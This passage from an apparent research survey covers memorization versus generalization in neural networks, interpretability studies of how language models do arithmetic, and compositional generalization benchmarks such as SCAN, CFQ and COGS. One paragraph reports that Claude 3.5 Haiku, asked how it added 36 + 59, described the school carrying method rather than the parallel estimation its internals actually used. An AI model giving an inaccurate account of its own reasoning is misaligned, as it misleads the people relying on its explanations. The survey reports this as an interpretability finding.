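Generalization is similarly transient in diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise. *First Learn, Then Memorize* (2026) describes a long period in which such a model generalizes before it starts to memorize its training set. This period lengthens as the training set grows, and stopping training within it avoids memorization. *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization* (2026) reports that the training time before memorization begins grows linearly with the size of the dataset and is shorter for larger models. The paper concludes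 that large image generators rarely memorize in practice because they are not trained for long enough.

Researchers disagree about whether enough variety can make generalization permanent. In *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026), the error on new tasks rises during training with 10 training tasks and falls steadily with 100. Raventós and colleagues found that, above their threshold, networks kept moving toward the generalizing predictor throughout training, which lasted up to 2 million steps. They took this as evidence that the networks were not simply undertrained. But on the urn task, Wurgaft and colleagues saw networks drift slowly toward memorizing even with many urns. According to their formula, the wait before memorization grows faster than the number of tasks, but it becomes infinite only if the two predictors end up giving practically the same answers on the training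 tasks.

### Separate circuits or one unfinished solution

In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) examined two-layer transformers trained on Markov chains and found a different circuit for each of the four strategies. The circuit that generalizes from pairs is an induction head, which finds earlier occurrences of the current symbol in the prompt and averages what came next. If the current symbol is C, and C was followed by F three times and by A once, the circuit gives F a higher probability than A.

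The circuit that memorizes with pairs, which Gibson and colleagues call a task recognition head, averages information about all neighboring pairs into an internal summary of which chain produced the prompt. Later parts of the network combine this summary with the current symbol to predict the next one. When the researchers inserted the summary from one chain's sequence while the network was processing a sequence from another, the network used the first chain's probabilities.

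The outcome changed at two thresholds in the number of training chains. The lower one, at about 94 chains, depends on how quickly the induction head forms relative to memorization. The induction head takes roughly the same time to form however many chains there are, whereas memorization slows down as chains are added. Whichever circuit predicts better early on gains influence over the output, and the other then receives a weaker training signal. Of 64 runs near the threshold that differed only in their random seed, some formed the induction head early, and the rest had not formed it after 50,000 steps. Slowing down the learning of the induction head roughly doubled the threshold. Supplying the identity of the chain, which made memorizing easier, raised it tenfold.

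The upper threshold, at about 7,000 chains, probably depends on capacity. Between the two thresholds, the network generalizes first and memorizes later. Above the upper one, it apparently can't store and retrieve the tables well enough for memorizing to improve on generalizing, so it keeps generalizing. Gibson and colleagues extrapolated this threshold from the growing length of the generalizing phase, since no finite run can show that a network will never memorize. A capacity limit could reconcile the conflicting results on whether generalization lasts, if Raventós's networks were above their limit and Wurgaft's were below theirs.

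Transience doesn't require competing circuits, however. Turnbull and Simon (2026), in *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning*, studied kernel machines, which use a fixed set of features and can't form circuits during training. On the task with hidden formulas, kernel machines first learn the average of the training formulas. With more data, they learn a simple correction based on the examples in the prompt, which brings them close to the generalizing predictor. They memorize the training collection only after learning its finer irregularities, which takes far more data, so on this account the generalizing solution is a partly learned version of the memorizing one.

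If so, the number of tasks should matter less than the irregularities in the collection. The coefficients of the formulas come from a bell curve, but any finite sample deviates from that curve. Turnbull and Simon trained 12-layer transformers on collections of 256 formulas each and varied one such deviation, in how often extreme values occur. When they removed this deviation, the transformer kept generalizing throughout training, and when they left 30% of it, the transformer memorized later than it did with the full deviation.

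This experiment covered only linear formulas and measured the transformers' outputs rather than their circuits, so it doesn't contradict Gibson and colleagues' findings about circuits for Markov chains. A network between memorizing and generalizing may be a mixture of two circuits on one task and a single half-learned solution on another.

### Larger networks memorize sooner

More parameters usually favor memorization. In the urn experiments, wider networks memorized more, and the fitted penalty on complexity shrank as width increased. Park and colleagues found that a network four times as wide needed 16 times as many chains to generalize from pairs. They note that this conflicts with earlier work by Kirsch and colleagues, who reported that wider networks learn to generalize faster.

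Raventós and colleagues found that making a small transformer wider or deeper raised the number of tasks it needed, but widening their larger one made no difference. Stronger weight decay lowered the number, as one would expect if it penalizes stored tasks, but it also made the networks less accurate.

Size can also affect whether a network memorizes before it learns the general rule. Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, trained transformers of many sizes on half the table for modular division. For each size, they measured how long the network took to generalize and how long a network of the same size took to memorize an equally large set of random answers. Small networks, including some with enough capacity to store the whole training set, generalized faster than they could memorize, so they showed no grokking delay. Larger networks memorized first and then grokked.

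The researchers fitted two laws to these times:

- memorizing time is proportional to e^(15.5 × f), where f is the share of the network's capacity that the training data would fill;
- generalizing time is proportional to 1 / P^1.11, where P is the number of parameters.

If the data would fill 40% of a network's capacity, doubling the network's size reduces that share to 20%. Memorizing then becomes about 22 times as fast, and generalizing only 2.2 times as fast. In a network with plenty of spare capacity, doubling the size speeds up generalizing more than memorizing. If the share falls from 5% to 2.5%, for instance, memorizing becomes only 1.5 times as fast. Memorizing is therefore faster than generalizing only within a range of network sizes, and this range narrows as the table grows.

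The laws predict that no network size will grok consistently on tables with a modulus above about 168. In the experiments, some sizes still did at 173, 181 and 191, but none did at 193, 197 or 199. The measured memorizing and generalizing times were also an inexact guide, since grokking typically began in networks about 32% smaller than the size at which the two times crossed. Song and Ye made this comparison on only ten moduli and found that the size of the error changed with the training settings.

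### Memorized errors that build on the rule

*Reason to Rote* found that memorizing can build on generalizing, so the two processes in the race are not necessarily independent. The researchers trained a small transformer on four-digit additions, 5% of which had wrong answers, and looked at the first digit of each answer. By step 4,000, the network gave the correct digit for nearly all the mislabeled sums, although its training data contained only wrong answers for them. After step 5,000, it began to reproduce the wrong answers. As with the urns, memorizing came later because it was the only way to reduce the remaining training loss.

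The network still computed the correct digit after it had memorized the wrong one. Decoding an intermediate layer produced the correct digit for about half of the mislabeled sums and the memorized digit for about a tenth. At the final layer, the memorized digit had almost completely replaced the correct one.

One of the mislabeled sums was 3536 + 4028, for which the training data gave 6108 instead of 7564. Before memorization, one neuron acted as a heuristic for the size of the answer, firing strongly when a sum was between 2,000 and 4,000 or between 7,000 and 9,000. Afterward it still followed broadly the same pattern, but its activation on this sum had fallen from 2.07 to 0.18. The network had stored the error by making an exception to a heuristic it already used, and the paper calls this an "outlier heuristic". When the researchers restored the higher layers' activations from before memorization,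 the network lost much of its memory of the wrong answers but still added new numbers correctly.

Another transformer learned to answer questions such as "Who is the crush of the mentor of Adam?", again with some wrong answers in its training data. When researchers removed the mentor's identity from the network's internal signals, it became worse at recalling the wrong answers it had memorized, though the effect on correct answers was larger. A lookup table could return a memorized answer without identifying Adam's mentor.

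These networks were small, and at most 10% of their training answers were wrong. Memorization may also depend on the rule more closely in some tasks and types of network than in others, since Doshi and colleagues could delete memorized errors and keep the rule.

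## How do language models do arithmetic without writing out the steps?

Language models can answer a problem such as 226 − 68 without writing out any working. They seem to do this by combining many partial clues about the answer, such as its rough size and its last digit. Researchers describe these clues in different ways and disagree about whether combining them counts as an algorithm.

Nikankin and colleagues studied arithmetic in four open models, Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J, none of them fine-tuned for it. They gave the models bare problems such as "226 - 68 =", with numbers up to 300. Language models process text in tokens, which can be words, parts of words or numbers. In these four models, 226 is one token and so is the answer, 158. The model therefore produces all three digits at once and can't work through them from right to left as a pupil would.

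### From 226 − 68 to 158

A transformer is a stack of layers, each with two main parts. Attention heads copy information from one token's position to another's. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) contains thousands of neurons and processes the information at each position separately.

To find out which parts matter for arithmetic, Nikankin and colleagues used a method called activation patching. They ran a model on "226 - 68 =" but replaced the output of one component with the output it had produced for another prompt, such as "21 + 17 =". If this made 158 much less likely, or 38 much more likely, the component mattered. In Llama3-8B, the important components form a short route:

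1. The first MLP adds numerical details to each number. One of its neurons responds to numbers above 100, such as 226, and another to numbers that end in 8, such as 68.
2. A few attention heads copy this information to the position of the equals sign, where the model produces its answer. One head copies the first number, one the minus sign and one the second number.
3. From about the middle of the model's 32 layers onward, the MLPs at that last position raise the logit of 158.

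The researchers then replaced the output of everything outside this circuit with its average over many prompts. The circuit alone preserved 96% of the model's performance, measured by how high the correct answer's logit was relative to the highest logit. In the later MLPs, about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough, though nearly half of these differed from one operation to another.

Many of the important neurons respond to recognizable patterns. One fires on subtractions whose answer is between 150 and 180, such as 226 − 68 = 158. Another responds to answers divisible by 8, so it does not respond to this one. Others respond to particular digits, such as a 1 in the hundreds place together with a 2 in the units place. One fires when a number is subtracted from itself, and raises the logit of 0. The neurons whose patterns match 226 − 68 each add a little to the logit of 158, and together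 they make it the highest.

### Testing the heuristics

Nikankin and colleagues listed heuristics they found in plots of neuron activity, then matched neurons to the list automatically. For a heuristic that applied to 1,000 problems, for example, they took the 1,000 problems to which a neuron responded most strongly and counted a match if the heuristic applied to at least 600 of them. By this standard, 91% of the 3,200 important neurons for each operation in Llama3-8B implemented at least one heuristic on the list.

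This figure depends on categories that people chose and on a threshold that allows a lot of mismatch. The researchers could not identify a pattern in the remaining 9% of neurons. They acknowledge that the model's own abstractions may differ from the ones people easily recognize.

Ablation gives stronger evidence because it tests whether the model uses the heuristics. When the researchers switched off all the neurons of one type, accuracy fell from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points on problems to which that heuristic applied, and by less on other problems. A complete collapse would have been surprising, since several other heuristics still favored the right answer. In a second experiment, for each problem, they switched off only neurons whose heuristics applied to it. This reduced accuracy far more than switching off the same number of neurons with irrelevant heuristics.

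To find out why Llama3-8B makes mistakes, the researchers also compared 50 problems that it got right with 50 that it got wrong. On average, more neurons applied to the problems it got wrong, although the researchers had suspected that too few heuristics might apply to them. Together, however, these neurons raised the correct answer's logit less. For instance, a neuron that usually fires when the first number is even might fail to fire on 226, or might fire but add little to the logit of 158. This explanation is tentative because the difference was small and the comparison left out how strongly the same neurons favored wrong answers.

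Using published copies of Pythia-6.9B from different stages of training, Nikankin and colleagues found that the model's heuristics accumulated gradually between steps 23,000 and 143,000, with no grokking-like switch from one mechanism to another. At each stage, the heuristics that lasted until the end of training provided an average of 79% of the total contribution from all heuristics. Switching off 25 relevant neurons per layer reduced accuracy to nearly zero at every stage, so the model is unlikely to have relied on a separate mechanism that the heuristics later replaced.

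The analysis can't rule out an earlier period of memorization, because it starts at the first stage with reasonable arithmetic performance. Also, even after training, Pythia-6.9B got only 30% of additions and 4% of subtractions right, compared with 97% and 96% for Llama3-8B, so a model that becomes good at arithmetic might develop differently.

### Numbers on a helix

In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) argue that GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B add with a version of the Clock. The Clock is an angle-adding method that Nanda and colleagues found in small networks trained on modular addition.

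On this account, the models represent each number from 0 to 99 as a point on a helix, the shape of a coiled spring. The position along the spring corresponds to the number's size, and the position around the coil corresponds to its remainder when divided by how many numbers fit in one turn. The models' helix has four circles instead of one, which repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. On the circle that repeats every 10 numbers, for example, all numbers with the same last digit share a position.

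Adding 47 and 38 on that circle means starting at position 7 and moving 8 positions forward, past 9 and around to 5, the last digit of the answer. On the circle with period 100, the same addition ends at position 85.

In GPT-J, attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the two numbers' helices to the last position. MLPs in layers 14 to 18 combine them into a helix for the sum, and MLPs in layers 19 to 27 convert that helix into logits.

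The main evidence again comes from patching, in which the researchers ran GPT-J on a problem with the wrong first number and then inserted the internal signal for the right one. This raised the logit of the right answer by up to 8.34. Inserting a signal reconstructed from only the nine values that describe a helix raised it by up to 7.21, compared with 3.09 for a polynomial with the same number of terms. Removing the helix from the model's signals damaged addition about as much as removing the signals altogether.

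The helix also helps explain GPT-J's errors. Suppose that each circle scores a candidate answer by the cosine of its angle from the right position, as in the modular networks, so that an exact match scores 1. With equal weights, the right answer to 47 + 38 scores 4. The neighboring number 86 scores only 1.1, because it is far from the right position on the circles with short periods. But 95 scores 3.8, because it matches 85 exactly on three circles and is close on the fourth. A small disturbance could therefore shift the answer by ten.

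GPT-J's wrong answers are often off by ten. In a blog post with the same title as the paper, Kantamneni reports that 45.7% of its wrong numerical answers were ten too low and 27.9% were ten too high. The researchers ruled out forgotten carries as the cause. They suspect that the later layers convert the helix into logits imperfectly.

### Rough size and exact remainder

Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, had already found such repeating patterns in GPT-2-XL. After they fine-tuned this older model on sums of numbers up to 260, it got 99.7% of unseen sums right. Fourier features are parts of the model's internal signals that rise and fall in regular waves as a number increases. Waves with long periods provide a rough size, and those with short periods provide remainders.

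For 15 + 93, one layer raised the logits of all even numbers, while another favored numbers ending in 8. Between layers 20 and 30, the model's provisional answers were usually wrong but often within ten of the correct one, so the model seemed to estimate the answer first and refine it later.

Filtering out one kind of wave at a time produced the errors that this account predicts. Without the long waves in its MLPs, the model's accuracy fell to 36%. It still got the last digit right, but its answers were off by amounts such as 10, 50 or 100. Without the short waves in its attention layers, accuracy fell to 78%, and the wrong answers were off by less than 6, so they were about the right size but had the wrong last digit.

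The waves came from pretraining on ordinary text. Zhou and colleagues trained a smaller model, GPT-2-small, on addition alone, and it reached only 54% accuracy. They then repeated the training with number embeddings from a pretrained model. Embeddings are the lists of values that represent each token when it enters the network. These embeddings already contained the waves, and with them GPT-2-small reached 100% in all five runs. Whether the model learned an accurate method therefore depended on how it represented numbers before this training began.

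Anthropic traced a similar combination in Claude 3.5 Haiku for 36 + 59. One path through the model estimates that the sum is near 92, while another looks up that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. Only 95 fits both well. But when asked how it got the answer, Claude describes the school method of adding 6 and 9 and carrying the 1. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic from people's written explanations, and learned to do mental arithmetic separately. A model's description of its own method is therefore weak evidence of what it does. Anthropic's tracing technique is also limited, capturing only a fraction of the computation even for short prompts.

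### Do these accounts conflict?

These studies largely describe the same mechanism at different levels. A neuron that fires when the answer leaves a remainder of 3 after division by 5 is a heuristic in Nikankin's terms and contributes to a wave with period 5 in Zhou's. A neuron that fires on answers between 150 and 180 helps estimate the answer's rough size. The helix describes how a model represents numbers, while the heuristics describe how individual neurons respond to them. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that they could replace the activity of GPT-J's most important neurons with combinations of waves and keep about 75% of the performance.

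Researchers still disagree about whether the model computes the sum before choosing an answer. In the Clock account, a helix representing the sum forms in the middle layers, and later layers read the answer from it. In the bag-of-heuristics account, separate neurons respond to different patterns, and their contributions are combined only in the logits. Kantamneni and Tegmark have good evidence that the helix for the sum exists in GPT-J, but they couldn't isolate the step that creates it from the helices of the two numbers. That step could consist of many heuristics. A neuron that fires on answers between 150 and 180 also depends on some information about the answer, which a helix could supply.

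The balance may also differ between models. The helix fits GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B well but Llama3.1-8B less well. In Nikankin's study, switching off heuristics had a larger effect in Llama3-70B than in GPT-J or Pythia-6.9B. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that the Llama models' different type of MLP favors other methods, and think language models probably combine several algorithms.

The helix works less well outside addition and subtraction. On integer division, multiplication by 1.5 and finding x in equations such as x − 7 = 0, it preserved less of GPT-J's performance than a general statistical summary of the same size. Nikankin and colleagues studied all four basic operations and regard Fourier features as one part of a broader mechanism.

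Under both accounts, GPT-J lacks a general rule for addition. It got 80.5% of sums right when the prompt included instructions and both numbers were below 100, and 23% when the prompt had no instructions and the numbers went up to 300. Its internal signals also change abruptly at 100, which suggests that it represents three-digit numbers differently. So even if GPT-J uses the Clock, it does so unreliably and perhaps only within a limited range.

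These results come mostly from small models released between 2019 and 2024, and they don't show how the much stronger models of late 2026 add. They also depend on how numbers are split into tokens. Nikankin and colleagues point out that the school method requires separate digits, so a model that receives each digit as its own token might learn something closer to it.

### Carries in models that read single digits

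Some newer models, including Qwen3 and Gemma 3, split numbers into single digits, but they still have to work out carries in advance because they write the answer from left to right.

*The Lookahead Limitation* hypothesizes that language models look only one digit ahead to predict a carry, which would cause more errors the more numbers a model adds together. With two numbers, the carry is uncertain only when the next column's digits add up to 9, which happens for 10% of random digit pairs. With three numbers, the carry into that column can be 0, 1 or 2, so the carry out of it is uncertain whenever the sum of its digits ends in 8 or 9, which happens 20% of the time. A fourth and a fifth number each raise this by another 10 percentage points.

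Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, replace this sharp limit with a gradual one. They studied Qwen3-4B as it added three ten-digit numbers, and propose that it estimates each carry as a continuous quantity, the carry potential:

carry potential = r₁/10 + r₂/100 + r₃/1,000 + …

Here r₁ is the sum of the digits in the next column to the right, r₂ the sum in the column after that, and so on. The whole-number part of the potential is the correct carry. For the hundreds digit of 347 + 258, the two columns to the right add up to 9 and 15, so the potential is 0.9 + 0.15 = 1.05 and the carry is 1.

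The model's estimate of the potential is noisy. If the noise pushes 1.05 below 1, the model drops the carry and writes 5 instead of 6 as the first digit of 605. Errors should therefore be common when the potential is near a whole number and rare when it is near the middle, such as 1.5. Qwen3-4B's errors followed this pattern, and noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 fit them best. At that level, a potential of 1.05 would lead to a wrong carry about 16% of the time, and a potential of 1.5 almost never would.

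Noise of this size could make a model appear to have a short lookahead. An extra unit in the next column changes the potential by 0.1, which is twice the noise, but an extra unit in the column after that changes it by only 0.01, which the noise mostly hides. The fitted noise also grew with the number of numbers being added, to 0.12 for four and 0.25 for five, so a model's effective lookahead may shrink on longer sums.

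To test whether the continuous quantity affects the answer, Wen and colleagues shifted the model's internal signal toward a higher or lower carry. This changed the digit the model wrote. In the examples they show, a smaller shift was enough when the quantity was close to a whole number.

They also trained probes, small classifiers that estimate a quantity from a network's internal signals. One probe estimated the sum of the digits in the current column and another the carry potential. Combining the two estimates reproduced 86.7% of the correct digits. Replacing the estimated carry with the true one raised this to 96.0%, while replacing the estimated column sum raised it only to 90.5%. Most of the difficulty therefore seems to come from the carry, while the model adds the digits within a column fairly reliably.

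This model of errors doesn't identify the circuit that computes the potential. It also fits the first and last digits of an answer less well than the digits in between.

### The same sum in symbols, words and code

Language models may solve a problem in one format and fail on the same problem in another. In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) gave Llama-3-8B multiplication problems, and it got 97% right when written as Python code, 75% as symbols and 65% as word problems. They wanted to know whether the model uses different neurons for each format or the same neurons with varying success.

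Identifying the most important neurons separately for each format revealed a common core. For addition and subtraction, keeping only the shared neurons in the later MLPs preserved nearly all of the model's performance once there were about 100 to 500 of them per layer. Switching off the shared neurons quickly degraded performance, while switching off random ones had little effect.

The researchers then took problems that the model solved when they were written as code or in words but got wrong when they were written in symbols. They copied the shared neurons' activity from the successful run into the failed one. This corrected more than 97% of the errors in addition and subtraction and 80 to 85% of those in multiplication. Copying the activity of random neurons corrected almost none.

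Naganna and colleagues conclude that the failures come from different activity in a shared circuit, not from separate circuits. The copying experiment is less decisive than its success rate suggests, because the copied activity came from late layers in a run in which the model had already reached the right answer, so it may have transferred the answer itself. In that case, the experiment would show that all formats use the same neurons to produce an answer, but not that the model calculates it in the same way.

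The shared neurons' roles were also only partly stable across the three formats. On average, 31% of these neurons matched exactly the same types of heuristic in all three, though the types overlapped considerably. For addition, the figure was 54%.

Claude 3.5 Haiku is a clearer example of a model using one heuristic in different contexts. Its lookup for adding numbers that end in 6 and 9 also fires where the text contains no explicit sum. In one case, the model had to fill in the publication year in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The answer is 1995, which is 36 years after 1959. When the researchers replaced this lookup with the one for 9 and 9, the predicted year changed to 1998. Its last digit now matched that of 9 + 9, which shows that the model used the same piece of arithmetic in a citation as in a sum.

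## How well do networks recombine known parts and handle longer problems?

Networks often handle new combinations of familiar parts correctly when those combinations resemble the ones in their training data. They do much worse when a combination has an unfamiliar structure or needs a longer answer than any they trained on. Writing out intermediate steps helps with both problems but doesn't solve either.

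Compositional generalization is the ability to handle new combinations of known parts. Someone who knows what "walk", "walk twice" and "jump" mean will understand "jump twice" on first hearing it. A network with a general rule for "twice" should too, but one that has learned "walk twice" and "run twice" as separate patterns may not.

### Commands, questions and sentences

*Generalization without Systematicity* (Lake and Baroni, 2017) introduced SCAN to test for this ability. SCAN is a miniature language of 20,910 commands made from 13 words, and a network has to translate each command into a series of actions. For "jump opposite left and walk thrice", the correct series is turn left, turn left, jump, walk, walk, walk. "Opposite left" puts two left turns before an action, "thrice" repeats an action three times, and "and" joins two series. A network that has learned these rules from other commands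 can translate this one without having seen it.

The researchers trained recurrent networks, an older type that reads a command word by word, and held out different groups of commands for testing. The table gives the accuracy of the best network on each test.

| Commands held out of training | Best accuracy |
|---|---|
| A random fifth of all commands | 99.8% |
| All commands that need more than 22 actions | 20.8% |
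| All commands that combine "turn left" with other words | 90.3% |
| All commands that combine "jump" with other words | 1.2% |

The last two tests require the same rules, but the results were very different. The network saw "turn left" only as a complete command, but it saw the left-turn action in many contexts, because commands such as "walk left" also include it. It saw the jumping action only by itself. The network's representation of "run" was close to those of "look" and "walk", but its representation of "jump" wasn't close to any other, so the network didn't apply to "jump" what it had learned about the other verbs.

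Accuracy on "jump" rose gradually, to 38% when training included 8 combinations, 78% with 16 and 88% with 32. A network that applied one rule to all verbs would not have needed these extra examples.

Even on "turn left", where the network succeeded, it hadn't learned a complete rule. In a typical run, all 45 errors were on commands in which "and" or "after" joined "turn left" or "turn left thrice" to another phrase. The network could translate "jump right and turn left twice" but not "jump right and turn left". This clustering of errors around particular phrases suggests that the network learned heuristics with gaps rather than a general rule for joining two commands.

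For SCAN, a person chooses which combinations to leave out of training. Keysers, Schärli and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring Compositional Generalization*, automated this choice. Their dataset, CFQ, contains 239,357 questions, mostly about films and the people who make them. The network has to translate each question into a database query. If the training data include "Who directed Inception?" and "Did Christopher Nolan produce Goldfinger?", a suitable test question is "Did Christopher Nolan direct Goldfinger?", which combines familiar parts in a new way.

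The researchers measured how much the training and test data differ as

divergence = 1 − Σ p^α × q^(1−α),

where p is the share of a given part or combination in the training data, q is its share in the test data, and the sum covers all parts or all combinations. Divergence is 0 if the shares are identical and 1 if nothing overlaps. For parts, α is 0.5. For combinations it is 0.1, so what matters most is whether a combination occurs in training at all. Making it ten times as common there increases its term in the sum by only 26%, whereas leaving it out reduces the term to zero.

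A search procedure then split the questions into training and test sets whose divergence was at most 0.02 for parts and about 0.7 for combinations. Three types of network scored 97 to 99% on random splits and 15 to 19% on these splits. Across many splits, the divergence of combinations predicted accuracy far better than differences in length did. The networks often ignored part of a question, such as "female" in a question about a female Spanish film producer.

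*COGS* (Kim and Linzen, 2020) compares how networks handle new uses of words and new sentence structures when translating English sentences into logical formulas. One case tests a word in a new position within a familiar structure. "Hedgehog" appears only as a subject in training, and the test makes it the object, as in "The baby liked the hedgehog." Another case tests a new structure. Phrases such as "the cake on the plate" appear only as objects in training, and the test uses them as subjects, as in "The cake on the table burned."

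A transformer got 96% of ordinary test sentences right, but only 35% of those with new combinations of known parts. It scored 99% when a verb it had seen only in the active voice appeared in the passive, and 87% when a common noun moved from object to subject. It scored zero when modified phrases moved from object to subject, and zero on sentences nested more deeply than any in its training data, such as "Emma said that Noah knew that Lucas saw that the cat danced."

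The transformer also scored zero on familiar structures when they contained names it had seen only in isolation. More examples helped with words, though. When Kim and Linzen gave the network 100 examples of each new word instead of one, overall accuracy rose from 35% to 63%, but accuracy on the two new structures they had tested with modified phrases and nested clauses stayed at zero.

### Why new structures are harder

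Part of the difficulty came from COGS's notation, which numbers the items in a formula by their position in the sentence. Modified phrases never appeared at the start of a training sentence, so the network never saw them with low numbers. *ReCOGS* (2023) argues that such incidental details strongly affect the scores. Adding filler words and changing the word order raised accuracy on modified subjects from zero to about 20%.

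Moisio, Creutz and Kurimo (2026) argue in *Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally* that networks learn new words more easily than new structures because training data usually contain many words of each type but very few structures. A network that has seen hundreds of nouns in the same positions has good evidence that nouns are interchangeable. It has much less evidence that "the cake" and "the cake on the plate" are interchangeable if it sees almost no other kinds of noun phrase.

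To test this, they used another kind of noun phrase, such as "a man painting the spaceship". When these phrases appeared as both subjects and objects in training, accuracy on modified subjects rose from zero to 32% on average, though it varied widely between runs. When they appeared only as subjects, accuracy was 0.2%. Both training sets gave the network practice with long subjects, so word order alone can't explain the improvement. Seeing the new phrases in both positions seems to have helped the network treat different noun phrases as members of one category.

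The amount of data didn't explain it either. In a related experiment, adding 60% more sentences of the existing kinds left accuracy at about 2%. This fits Raventós and colleagues' finding that more examples of the same few tasks can make a network memorize them, while a wider variety of tasks favors a general solution.

### What newer models score

Pretrained language models do much better on some of these tests. In *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization*, Fu and Liu (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, two small models from 2024. The models averaged 79 to 84% on the difficult CFQ splits, compared with less than 20% for the 2019 networks. They scored 81 to 84% on COGS, but these scores may not be comparable with earlier results because the test set had only 3,000 sentences, while the original test of new combinations had 21,000.

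Progress on SCAN was much smaller. On commands that need more actions than any in training, the models scored 12 to 23%, about the same as the best recurrent network of 2017. On "turn left" they scored 69 to 79%, below that network's 90%.

Some of these scores came from ordinary fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate correct answers token by token. Others came from additional reinforcement learning, in which it generates whole answers and receives a reward for good ones. On the longer SCAN commands, reinforcement learning raised Llama's accuracy from 12% to 23%. But when the model had ten tries and needed only one correct answer, both versions succeeded about 24% of the time. Reinforcement learning had mainly made the model more likely to give correct answers it could already produce.

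These results don't show what the strongest models of late 2026 can do, and they don't separate the benefits of pretraining from those of model size. The benchmarks have also been public for years, so a model may have seen parts of them in training.

A specialized system that receives the language's rules as part of its input reached 99.6% on SCAN, according to *A Neuroscience-Inspired Dual-Process Model of Compositional Generalization* (2025). But *Can Constructions "SCAN" Compositionality ?* (2025) points out that methods with near-perfect scores need either extra training data or drastic changes to the network that nobody has shown to work at larger scale. *Jump to better conclusions* (2018) also argued that SCAN doesn't necessarily test strong generalization, so a high score is limited evidence of it.

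### Training the skill itself

Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni, who created SCAN, later tried to teach the skill directly. In *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network* (2023), they trained a transformer on a long series of small invented languages. For each one, it received a few translated examples and had to translate new phrases. For example, if "dax" means a red circle, "dax fep" means three red circles and "wif" means a green circle, then "wif fep" should mean three green circles. Because the words changed meaning from one language to the next, the network couldn't rely on stored meanings and had to learn how to infer and combine new ones.

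On these puzzles, the network was about as accurate as human volunteers. The same method reduced errors to about 1% or less on SCAN's "jump" test and on the COGS tests that use familiar structures. It failed completely on SCAN's longer commands and on new structures in COGS. The network had learned a rule that worked with new vocabularies, but only for the lengths and structures it had practiced.

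### Which orderings training has to cover

A combination of functions can look new without requiring anything new of the network. *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers* (Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues, 2026) showed this with small transformers that applied several functions in a row to a six-letter string. "Direct" models produced only the final result, while "step-by-step" models also wrote the result after each function.

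Some of the functions were simple operations, such as sorting the letters, keeping only the vowels or picking the most frequent letter. Direct models did well on many new orderings of these functions, but different orderings often give the same result. For "banana", picking the most frequent letter and then keeping only the vowels gives "a", and sorting the letters first gives the same answer. A model that has learned the overall effect of one ordering can reuse it for another that gives the same result, without combining any functions.

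Other orderings have different effects. Moving each letter of "banana" one place forward in the alphabet and then keeping only the vowels gives "oo", while keeping only the vowels first gives "bbb". Direct models got 4% right when the test excluded any ordering that had the same effect, even approximately, as one from training, and 70% when every test ordering had an equivalent in training.

Experiments with functions that replace each letter according to a random code confirmed this. Every new ordering of these codes has a new overall effect. Models that answered directly scored zero even with two codes in a row, while models that worked step by step were nearly perfect when the number of codes matched their training.

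Step-by-step models also had a weakness, however. Their accuracy fell when functions appeared in different positions than in training. Pruthi and colleagues measured this mismatch as

(1/k) × Σ KL(test distribution at position j ‖ training distribution at position j),

where k is the number of functions in a row, the sum runs over all positions, and KL is a standard measure of how much one set of probabilities differs from another. Suppose sorting comes first in half of the test sequences. If it also came first in half of the training sequences, the first position adds nothing to the sum. If it came first in only a tenth of them, and one other function took all the remaining cases, the first position adds about 0.51. As the total grew, both kinds of model became steadily less accurate.

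A general rule for applying a function would work the same way in any position. Writing out the steps let the networks produce results they had never seen, but what they learned about each function was still partly tied to its position.

Pruthi and colleagues found a similar effect in a larger model when they fine-tuned Llama3-8B to predict the output of computer programs. Accuracy on a new program improved substantially if training included another program that computes the same thing, and only slightly otherwise. Real programs differ in many ways besides the order of their operations, so this experiment doesn't isolate the cause as well as the string experiments do.

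### Leaving the combining to a program

The software around a language model can do some of the combining. This software, called a harness, controls what text the model receives, which tools it can use and when it runs again. Many harnesses add every action and result to a single prompt, which on a long task soon becomes unlike anything in the model's training data.

*Language model harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers* (Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab, 2026) studies an alternative called a Recursive Language Model. It stores a long document outside the prompt, and the main model writes code that divides the document into pieces and sends each piece to a fresh copy of the model. If the task is to classify every question in a list, a list eight times as long needs more calls, but each call still resembles those in training.

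The researchers trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on short tasks, both with and without harnesses, and tested it on tasks 2 to 64 times as long. In the most extreme case, training documents had 32,000 to 64,000 tokens and test documents had 2 to 4 million. Without a harness, the model often learned the short tasks better, but its performance on long ones did not improve as much. With the recursive harness, performance on the long tasks closely followed performance on the short ones.

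Other harnesses also helped when a short program could solve the whole task, but they did worse when many pieces of text required separate judgments. One of them learned habits, such as writing out long intermediate lists by hand, that worked on short documents but not on long ones.

The learned strategy also transferred between subjects. Training the model to find texts with a similar writing style made it better at finding similar mathematics problems, because both tasks involve comparing and ranking many documents. In a separate experiment, training a 27-billion-parameter model on simplified, synthetic versions of the calls it would handle improved its results on eight demanding benchmarks by an average of 26.9% and halved its token use.

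These results show compositional generalization by the whole system. The network inside it mostly handles problems similar to those it was trained on, and ordinary code repeats the steps. This approach is useful in practice, but only when the task can be divided into pieces and the model handles each piece reliably.

### Shortcuts through a long sequence

Long inputs are difficult for a transformer partly because it has a fixed number of layers. For example, a simple machine can check whether a sequence of zeros and ones contains an odd number of ones by storing "even" or "odd" and switching at every 1. This takes one step per symbol, so a sequence of 1,000 symbols takes 1,000 steps, far more than a transformer has layers.

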